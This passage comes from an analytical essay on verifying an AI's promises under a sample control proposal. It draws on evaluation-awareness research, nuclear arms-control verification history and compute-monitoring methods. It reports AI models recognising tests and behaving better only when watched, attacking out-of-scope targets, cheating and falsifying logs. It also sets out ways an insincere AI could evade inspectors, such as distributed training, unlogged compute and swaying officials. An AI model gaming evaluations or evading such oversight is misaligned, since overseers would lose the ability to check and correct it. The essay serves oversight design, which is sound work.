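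The correlated failure is therefore real but narrower than Rost's first account suggests, and much depends on what triggers the sanction. If the commission in the sample proposal may cut the power only after finding "undue influence", it has to make a judgement it isn't equipped to make. It can act without understanding the AI's reasoning if it has to cut the power whenever a meter passes a set figure or the company turns an inspector away. Such triggers work well for the computing limit and partly for the ban on unlisted copies, but nobody has an equivalent for undisclosed plans. Officials whom the AI had won over might also fail to give the order, whatever the meter read.

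Outside monitoring is thus evidence of good faith only where people can gather the evidence and understand it. The AI's willingness to accept monitors is informative only in the same cases, because an insincere AI would resist inspectors who could find something but would have no reason to resist inspectors who couldn't. Outside judges are still partly useful. People can keep the power to decide a case, but if the facts come only from the AI, it will win most factual disputes.

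### Compliance that hurts

To use the last diagnostic, an assessor has to know that the proposer complied and that it would have preferred not to. That preference is hard to establish even in human politics. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a draft EU law on the right to collective action intruded on national powers. It was the first time that enough parliaments had objected to force the European Commission to review a proposal. The Commission withdrew the draft but, as Rost recounts, said it did so because the draft lacked support among member governments, not because it accepted the objection. The procedure may have restrained the Commission, or it may have made no difference. If a proposer is patient, even compliance at a sacrifice would tell an assessor little about its good faith.

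Good behaviour is informative when the AI believes it could break the rules and get away with it, and testers can try to stage such a situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target on nearby infrastructure that was not part of the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. This is close to what an assessor would want to see, but OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in one artificial setting does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. The result would also be much weaker evidence if the model could tell that the temptation was staged.

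Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that during a stretch of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya point out in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this stretch included no training on alignment tasks. Apollo's figures for Astra a year later were higher, at 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting (against 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5) and 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. The models and tests differ, so these figures do not form a clean trend with the earlier ones. Apollo concluded that, given so much awareness and only three days of testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour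 were not substantial evidence of alignment or of misalignment. In the terms used here, the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Those figures count only suspicion that a model wrote down. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks, or whether they act on the answer.

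The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they see signs of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, reports one of the larger effects, from a quick experiment it calls very tentative. The experiment used a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheats. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. An assessor who ran only the labelled test would have underestimated the newer model's cheating by a factor of almost five.

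Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the reverse in a study that OpenAI relies on. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly matched cases from real coding work. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Yet all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

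That finding is less reassuring about self-binding than it first appears, because a proposer that drafted the rules would already know what its inspectors were looking for. It would be like the models that guessed correctly, which were the ones that looked best.

Other results are weaker. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of those in which the model went on steering the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39 per cent of the others, but the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that the right behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse, and then poured the hazardous liquid anyway. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026)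 reports that the model's internal representations can largely separate tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Five months later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quoted Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. An assessor cannot correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

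Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse, since an attack on a simulated target harms nobody. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets, often while considering that they might be simulated. The Institute could not say how much this had influenced the attacks. It added that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

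For a record of good behaviour, the main effect is on d. Suppose outside checks would catch a violation with probability 0.1 each month, but an insincere AI recognises nine in ten checks in advance and obeys the rules during them. The detection probability d then falls to 0.01, and the belief in sincerity after 20 clean months falls from 0.89 to 0.55. The AI would not need this skill if people announced that the first two years were a trial period, because it would know that it was being watched throughout.

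Training can produce the same ambiguity. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 had a strong incentive to falsify a log. Between a late stage of its capability training and its release, the misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of samples, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about who was checking. They warn that good behaviour that depends on a belief in monitoring may stop wherever a model concludes that nobody is looking. They found little sign of this in use. They confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and none of these showed awareness of being in real deployment.

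Testers can recover some of the lost value by making tests more like real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, well below the rates in Apollo's artificial scenarios. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion does not fully explain the improvement.

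A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested could still have contributed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that learning about tests in training may make models safer even when they never mention a test. Anthropic's researchers investigated this by suppressing the internal representations of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This might mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. It might also mean that suspicion of a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious in real use.

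Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This problem would be worst with a proposer more capable than anyone who could write its tests. An assessor would learn a good deal if such a proposer failed a staged temptation. A pass would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, making it almost no evidence of good faith, unless the testers had evidence from a source other than the proposer that it had believed the temptation was real.

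## What arms control did when one side could see more than the others

Governments have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A few states have reconnaissance satellites, worldwide seismometer networks and many analysts, while others that sign the same treaties have almost none of these. Diplomats call the equipment that a state uses to check on other states its national technical means. In 1963, after failing to agree on inspections, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and left verification to these means. States with the equipment could accept this, but the others had no way to check compliance. Later negotiators tried several ways of sharing the work of verification, and their results are the closest thing to a track record for anyone assessing an AI's offer.

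### Who can start an inspection

Between 1994 and 1996, diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. A distant seismometer may not show whether a tremor was an explosion or an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The negotiators disagreed about what evidence a state would need to request a visit. Johnson (1996) set out their positions in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, written while the talks were still going on.

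China, India and Pakistan at first wanted to exclude national technical means. Later they were willing to accept some surveillance data, but only under strict controls and if the treaty's own monitoring network corroborated it. China and several leading non-aligned states argued that intelligence was biased and that most states had no access to it. They had a recent grievance, because in the first half of 1996 American news media had accused India, China, Pakistan and Russia in turn of suspicious activities. The stories reportedly came from US intelligence sources, and nobody corroborated them in public.

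The United States replied that verification would not be credible unless a state could support its request for an inspection with any relevant evidence. Britain, France and the United States also wanted inspections to begin almost automatically, because some traces of an explosion soon disappear. The American position hardened because parts of the country's defence and intelligence agencies were reportedly threatening to block ratification if the delegation gave way. Johnson reports that some in Geneva feared American opponents of the ban were demanding stricter verification to wreck the treaty. Someone assessing an AI's offer may meet the same tactic, since a rival developer could ask for impossible proof just to prevent a deal.

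The final text gave each side part of what it wanted. Under Article IV of the treaty, a state may base its request on data from the common network, on "any relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", or on both. It must have obtained the information in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, so other states can object to information gained by spying.

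The negotiators also disagreed about the voting rule. The United States, Britain and France wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. Russia and Israel wanted the council to vote in favour first, and China, India and Pakistan wanted that vote to require a two-thirds majority. Under the final text, 30 of the council's 51 members must vote in favour, and the council has 96 hours to decide. Thirty is more than a bare majority (26) but fewer than two-thirds (34), and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

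One state's intelligence can therefore help start an inspection, but an international team then gathers its own evidence at the site. This is a sensible way to use information from a party that is not fully trusted. The commission in the sample proposal could treat the AI's reports about other companies the same way, by sending people to look whenever the AI claimed to have found a rival's hidden data centre. The method fails when the AI is the suspect, because an AI that had broken its rules would not supply the evidence. People must be able to inspect the AI on the basis of their own evidence, or without any evidence, as with random visits.

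The voting rule also matters more when the inspected party is persuasive. If the commission needed a large vote in favour, the AI could stop an inspection by making enough members unsure. Under the American rule, it would have to persuade a majority to publicly oppose the inspection. The American rule would lead to more needless inspections, and governments had reason to fear that rivals would use those to spy. But that rule still seems safer when an AI might be influencing officials.

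Two other moves from the talks could recur in negotiations over AI. In May 1996 Russia proposed giving an inspected state wide powers to keep inspectors out of sensitive areas. American officials complained that a state could then call a site sensitive because it had broken the treaty there. An AI company could also call its training code sensitive to hide a violation. Shortly before the deadline, China dropped its long-standing demand that the treaty allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Johnson thought the demand might always have been a smokescreen that let China appear flexible while it held firm on monitoring and inspections. A proposer could likewise give up something it never needed and ask for weaker checks in return.

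### What a shared network leaves open

The test-ban treaty also provides for an International Monitoring System, whose data do not come from any one state's intelligence service. According to the CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, 307 of its 337 planned facilities are certified. They record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. The system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six tests that North Korea has declared, so no government had to rely on the United States for evidence of them.

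Disputes over smaller explosions are harder to settle. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China on 6 February 2026 of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno said that China had concealed its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. China called the accusation groundless and said that Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

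Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said on the day of the accusation that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February another American official gave a time and a magnitude, 2.75, for the alleged test. That day Floyd said in a second statement (CTBTO 2026) that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the official gave. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, but Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the events the first time.

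NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, analysed the signal independently and found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves. This pattern fits an explosion but can also come from an earthquake, especially when the record comes from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Osugi reports that it estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies which found that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 300 tonnes would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, so the signal fits the American account, though it also fits a small natural earthquake.

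The United States may have other evidence, but by March 2026 it had published nothing that settled the matter. Osugi notes that nobody had announced finding radioactive traces, which would have been direct evidence of a nuclear explosion, and could not tell why Washington was so confident. Below the network's detection threshold, other governments had to decide, as they had before the network existed, whether to believe the best-equipped party, which also had an interest in the answer.

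The treaty's remedy for this is to let states ask each other for clarification and then request an on-site inspection, but they can do so only once the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of these ratifications are still missing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified, so both the accuser and the accused are helping to prevent inspections. Even with the treaty in force, Osugi points out, the organisation would only supply data, and member states would make the final judgement on what an event was.

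An assessor offered a shared monitoring system should therefore ask for its detection threshold and work out what a violator could gain below it. According to the National Academies, tests under 100 tonnes could help a state check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help it improve its designs. The detection probability d from the earlier calculation is close to 1 for a large test but may be close to 0 for a small, well-hidden one. The assessor should use the lower value, because a violator would choose the small test. The same reasoning applies to an AI that could spread forbidden work over many small sites.

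Detection thresholds can also differ from place to place. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who say that records of past explosions at a known test site may let the network detect new explosions of only a few tonnes there. Inspectors of an AI would similarly do best at sites whose normal activity they had already recorded, which is a reason to start recording before any dispute. The power to make follow-up visits should also take effect on the first day, before the proposer receives anything in return for its promises.

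### The satellite agency that nobody could build

A plan for an international satellite agency made less progress than the seismic network. In May 1978, at the first UN special session on disarmament, the President of France proposed an agency that would help verify arms agreements at the request of their parties and investigate crises at the request of the Security Council. Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, writes that the agency would have broken the superpowers' monopoly on surveillance from space.

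The Soviet Union had once been shut out of that monopoly. Dorn (1987) recounts in *Peacekeeping Satellites* that it campaigned at the UN against American reconnaissance satellites, calling them illegal. In September 1963 its delegate dropped the usual complaint, and by then there was evidence that the Soviet Union had such satellites too. By the time of the French proposal, both superpowers could watch each other from orbit, and neither had much to gain from letting others join in.

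The UN asked its members for their views and published 38 replies in *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). Austria complained that almost all states could not observe the nuclear weapons that threatened them, and that only the states that owned those weapons could verify each other's capacities. Most governments supported the idea, though many wanted to know more about the technology, the cost and who would interpret the pictures. Only Cuba and the United States opposed it.

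In its reply, the United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable in the foreseeable future", and some of its arguments were serious. It argued that members would have to agree on where to point the satellites and on what the pictures showed. If they needed consensus, they would soon be paralysed, and if they voted, many governments would reject the result on a matter of national security. Analysts would often need information from other secret sources to interpret an image. States would not hand over their own images, because these could reveal what their satellites could see and so help violators evade them. The United States concluded that the parties to each agreement could verify it most effectively themselves, which offered little to a party without satellites.

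It also warned that the agency might cost as much as the whole UN budget. UNODA's *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983), a study by a group of government experts, then examined the question. According to Dorn's summary, it found that even the most ambitious version, with four satellites, would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual arms spending. Both estimates could be right, because the UN's budget was tiny compared with that spending. The governments funding the agency could easily have afforded it if they had wanted it.

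In 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 for a preliminary study, with 18 abstentions from the Soviet bloc and the United States. In 1982 it voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to request a report on practical arrangements. The United States abstained again, and the Soviet Union voted against, arguing that the proposed agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. In October 1983 the Secretary-General reported that the Assembly would have to decide on a process and a legal framework for creating the agency. By 1987, when Dorn was writing, the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal again.

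The agency's supporters had enough votes but lacked the satellites it would need. France expected the agency to acquire its own equipment gradually. Until then, it would have needed help from other states, including the two governments most opposed to it. Spain pointed out that the agency would be fully autonomous only once it could launch its own satellites and receive, process and interpret the data itself. The United States, which opposed the agency, said it was unrealistic to imagine one that depended on whatever data governments selected for it.

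The monopoly weakened anyway, because other countries built their own satellites. France, working with Sweden and Belgium, launched one whose 10-metre-resolution pictures anybody could buy. Decades later, in December 2023, the *New York Times* reported new drilling at China's old test site, based on an outside analyst's reading of satellite images.

An assessor should give no weight to an independent inspectorate that the AI offers to help equip later until the inspectorate has its equipment and can run it without help. The number of governments that approve of the plan makes little difference. An assessor should prefer instruments that people can buy or build without the proposer's consent, even if they are cruder than what the proposer offers to share. For example, a picture with a resolution of 10 metres misses a great deal, but the owner of a better camera has not chosen what it shows.

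### Whose instrument, and who trusts it

Sometimes an inspector has to use an instrument inside the other side's building. Several governments have rehearsed this for a future treaty under which a state would dismantle nuclear warheads while foreign inspectors watched. The host must keep the warhead's design secret, both for its own security and because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help others build nuclear weapons. It therefore worries that the inspectors' own detector may record too much, while the inspectors worry that the host could rig any detector it supplies.

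*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes how each side needs to check the inspection instrument. In certification, the host makes sure that the instrument will not reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspectors make sure that it works as designed and that its readings are genuine. The inspectors need to authenticate the instrument at every inspection, even if the two sides built it together, because it will probably have stayed with the host in the meantime and the host could have tampered with it.

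The usual compromise is an information barrier, a device that takes a full measurement but displays only pass or fail. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes how either side could abuse one. An inspector could secretly extract the hidden data, or the owner could alter the device so that a harmless object passed as a warhead.

Britain and Norway tested such a device, called an information barrier, in a June 2009 exercise (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, 2010). Norway played a nuclear-armed state, and Britain played a state without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The two countries had designed the information barrier jointly, and each had built a copy. It showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red light if it did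 not, then erased its data. It was built in modules from ordinary commercial parts. Before using it, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then take the original away to examine.

All the other equipment inside the dismantlement area belonged to the host, whose staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. But the inspectors controlled a cheap and important safeguard against tampering with the host's seals. They mixed glitter into glue and put it on each seal, creating a random pattern that nobody could easily copy. They then photographed the patterns and compared the pictures using their own software at a separate work station, so the host could not secretly replace a seal even though it supplied them.

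The exercise also exposed gaps. Some seals peeled off painted walls. The host covered some tools to protect secrets, and the covers could have hidden radioactive material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could take measurements unsupervised. The players only pretended to authenticate the host's equipment. Most seriously, the inspectors had no way to establish that the object they were given at the start was a real weapon of the declared type, and an unbroken record of its movements is of limited use if it was a decoy. Norway and Britain call this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

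Both teams ended the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what their report calls "obvious weaknesses". Relations also became friendlier during the work. The report says this is useful for building trust but needs to be managed so that inspectors keep a professional distance. An AI that was good at getting on with people could make that distance much harder to keep. Inspectors' confidence is poor evidence of what they have verified, so an assessor should instead ask what a cheat would have had to do to fool them.

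Governments can also get used to doing without checks. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo point out in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the arms treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2002 had no verification provisions, although their treaties of 1991 and 2010 had demanding ones.

The United States and Britain could go further in their joint work because a 1958 agreement lets them share classified information about nuclear weapons. If a method leaked a secret, the other side was allowed to know it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), part of the US Department of Energy, describes a 2005 trial in which experts from both countries measured unidentified objects. They then compared their measurements with a set of declarations and judged whether the measurements supported each one, contradicted it or were inconclusive. They learned what the objects were only afterwards.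 A trial like this shows inspectors how often their method is wrong, but it requires someone who knows the truth and is willing to reveal it.

The same programme found that detecting nuclear material in a container is fairly simple, but showing that a container has none is harder, because shielding can block the signal. To show indirectly that all of a warhead's material is in one container, inspectors have to define what counts as "everywhere else" and then search it. The promise in clause (b) of the sample proposal, that no copies of the AI are running outside the list, has the same problem on a far larger scale.

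How staff answered questions also affected trust. When American visitors came to a British weapons plant in 2002, selected staff answered their questions freely. At an American plant in 2006, staff gave scripted answers, and the British visitors at first wondered whether they were real employees. Spontaneous answers from people are at least weak evidence of honesty, because people find it hard to keep up a false story under questioning. But an AI could answer almost any question fluently and consistently, whether or not its answers were true.

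The biggest quarrel came in the exercise of 2010 and 2011, in which Britain hosted the dismantling of a realistic mock weapon containing real nuclear material. Hauck and Russell describe it in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes. The inspectors had not expected to explain why they wanted a particular authentication task or rejected a piece of equipment. The host thought it should have an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could make an honest state look as if it were cheating. The inspectors found the host's questions intrusive and controlling. When they refused to answer, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

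This exercise was between two close allies pretending to be adversaries. Both sides' concerns were valid, because an honest proposer needs protection from false alarms, but a dishonest one could use that protection to learn exactly how the inspectors work. The safest arrangement may be for both sides to agree on the instrument and the rules in advance, and for the inspectors alone to make some later choices at random.

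The method that Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) depends on a random choice of this kind. In mathematics, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, unless Alice had prepared an uneven pair and Bob happened to leave it unchecked. If she prepared only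 one uneven pair, the chance of that is one in ten. Bob learns next to nothing about how many marbles the bags held, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

With warheads, the marbles are neutrons. The inspectors have a reference warhead that they accept as genuine and want to know whether another item is the same. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and strikes an array of detectors behind it, which would normally produce a picture of the design. Suppose that the reference warhead lets r neutrons reach one particular detector. The host secretly loads that detector beforehand with N − r counts, where N is the same for every detector. After the test, a genuine warhead gives

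(N − r) + r = N.

Every detector then reads N, apart from statistical noise, so the inspectors see the same blank picture for any design. If the host presents a fake that lets through t neutrons at that point, the detector reads N + (t − r), and the differences appear in the picture.

A dishonest host might try to load one array to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which array to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test. They have an even chance of putting the doctored array behind the wrong object, where it will show a pattern. The probability that a cheat survives five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Glaser (2015) gives the inspectors' confidence as 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. An honest host reveals nothing, so the inspectors can examine all the data and no longer need a barrier that somebody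 could tamper with.

In 2012 computer simulations, an earlier version of the method detected a warhead component with 800 grams of plutonium removed and another in which lead had replaced the plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed they could compare real objects this way.

The initialization problem remains, because the method can show only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a decoy, the inspectors will approve any number of identical decoys. A similar comparison might one day show, without exposing the model's weights, that a company is running the AI model that outside evaluators examined, but it would not show that they had judged the model correctly. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) says that the need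 for secrecy will probably rule out complete confidence in any case. Participants in a later multinational exercise were more hopeful, concluding that monitored dismantlement should be possible, although hard problems remained (IPNDV, *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*).

For any instrument, an assessor should ask which part of the process the proposer can neither predict nor control. In the British-Norwegian exercise it was the pattern of the glitter, and in the zero-knowledge method it is the choice of array. If an AI company owns the meters that measure its computing power, inspectors need something comparable, such as the right to replace any meter without notice. The assessor should also ask how anyone knows that the reference item used for comparison was genuine.

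### Evidence that the weaker side could read

In all four cases, the weaker parties lacked data or access much more than they lacked understanding. NORSAR could not tell what had happened in China in 2020, but its seismologists knew which features of the signal mattered and why one good station was not enough. Norway had no nuclear weapons, yet its scientists helped design the information barrier, and Britain said they had challenged its long-standing opinions. When Austria asked for independent experts to interpret satellite pictures, it could assume such experts existed or that governments could train them. The United States was right that interpretation was difficult, but outsiders learned to do it once they could get the pictures.

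More sharing would therefore have solved much of the problem in arms control, and the obstacles to it were mainly secrecy, money and political will. For an AI, sharing would help far more with checking the computing limit in clause (a) than with checking the promise in clause (d) to have no undisclosed plans, because people have no instrument for checking that promise.

Nuclear material was also easier to inspect than an AI would be. The host of a dismantlement exercise might try to cheat, but plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present, whereas an AI may recognise a test and behave differently. The superpowers were about equally skilled at checking on each other, so each had a rival able to understand its secrets. People facing a single dominant AI might have no comparable rival to help them check it.

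## Writing rules whose results people can check themselves

When people can't check whether a promise is being kept, they can sometimes ask for a different promise that they can check. A landlord cannot tell whether a tenant is careful with water, but she can write a limit into the lease and read the meter. This is an outcome check. People can use one on an AI by testing its compliance through results they can see for themselves, without understanding how the AI works or trusting its report. To write a clause that allows this, drafters ask what would be different in the world if the AI broke its promise, and then forbid that. The new clause usually covers less than the old one, so they should also write down what it leaves out.

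### Chips and electricity

Clause (a) of the sample proposal, which limits the AI's computing power, is the easiest to rewrite this way. Suppose the commission wants to know how much computing an AI can do in 30 days with 10,000 chips. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice programs use only part of that, perhaps 40 per cent. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

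10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Each chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the whole site draws about 15 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. An electricity company can measure a load of that size where the cable enters the site, without asking the AI.

The reading gives only a rough idea of how much computing was done. If the AI kept the same chips fully busy, they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a newer type of chip might do three times as much work per watt. The commission therefore has to know the number and type of chips at the site, and it should assume that the AI keeps them fully busy.

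How often someone must read the meter depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 10,000 chips in the example would pass the lower threshold in 42 minutes and the higher one in less than three days, so a monthly reading would come too late.

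The draft treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips alone would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 625 such groups would match the large data centre if they could all work on one model. Each group would draw only 24 kilowatts, which an electricity company would not find unusual. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this kind of distributed training as one of the core difficulties of verification. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chips pass through a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch from the factory onwards.

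*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, describes how governments could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the owner's declarations are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think that any one of them, if complete, could be enough on its own.

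| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but using them for verification needs more research | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Needs research; engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
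| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total computing, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Needs research; engineers could add the sensors to existing sites | Inspectors need their own trusted computers, and a cheat might design work to fool the samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Close to ready | Depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
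| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Has precedents | Depends on how well the staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by spying | Has precedents | Other countries find the evidence hard to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance much sooner. But Baker and colleagues were considering governments and companies, which need engineers to train a secret model, and any of those engineers might reveal it. An AI that ran the data centre itself might need no human accomplices. In that case, the layers that rely on people would mostly check the company, and the chip and sensor layers that could check the AI are still unfinished.

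Scher and Thiergart point out that, with permission, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, while most of the other methods they describe need years of research. They think engineers could take less than two years to design and test one type of tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. Another method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer in its place from somewhere else.

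A power meter records that chips were working but not what they were working on. To find out, inspectors could audit the computing. The company would log every job, and the inspectors would re-run randomly chosen pieces of the log on trusted computers and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the log were false, a sample of 60 pieces would include at least one false piece with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The inspectors would then add up the chip-hours used by the verified jobs to see whether enough were left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

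Those accounts are hard to balance. Suppose the company logs a job that keeps the chips 40 per cent busy, but they are really 50 per cent busy because they are also running a secret project. In 30 days the project would get about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. The inspectors might notice if they knew how much power the logged job should draw, but Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an unsolved problem. Clause (a) avoids the problem because it limits all of the AI's computing, whatever its purpose, so the commission needs to know only the number of chips, their type and how much electricity they use. The commission should be reluctant to replace clause (a) with one that limits only training.

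Physical limits can also replace part of clause (b), in which the AI promises not to run copies of itself outside a list of data centres. People cannot search every computer for copies, but they can limit how much data leaves the listed buildings. If the AI's files take up a terabyte and the outgoing cable carries at most 10 kilobytes a second, sending a full copy would take more than three years. The AI could still send about 1,700 words a second. Scher and Thiergart describe a related limit that would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could then answer questions in text but not join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

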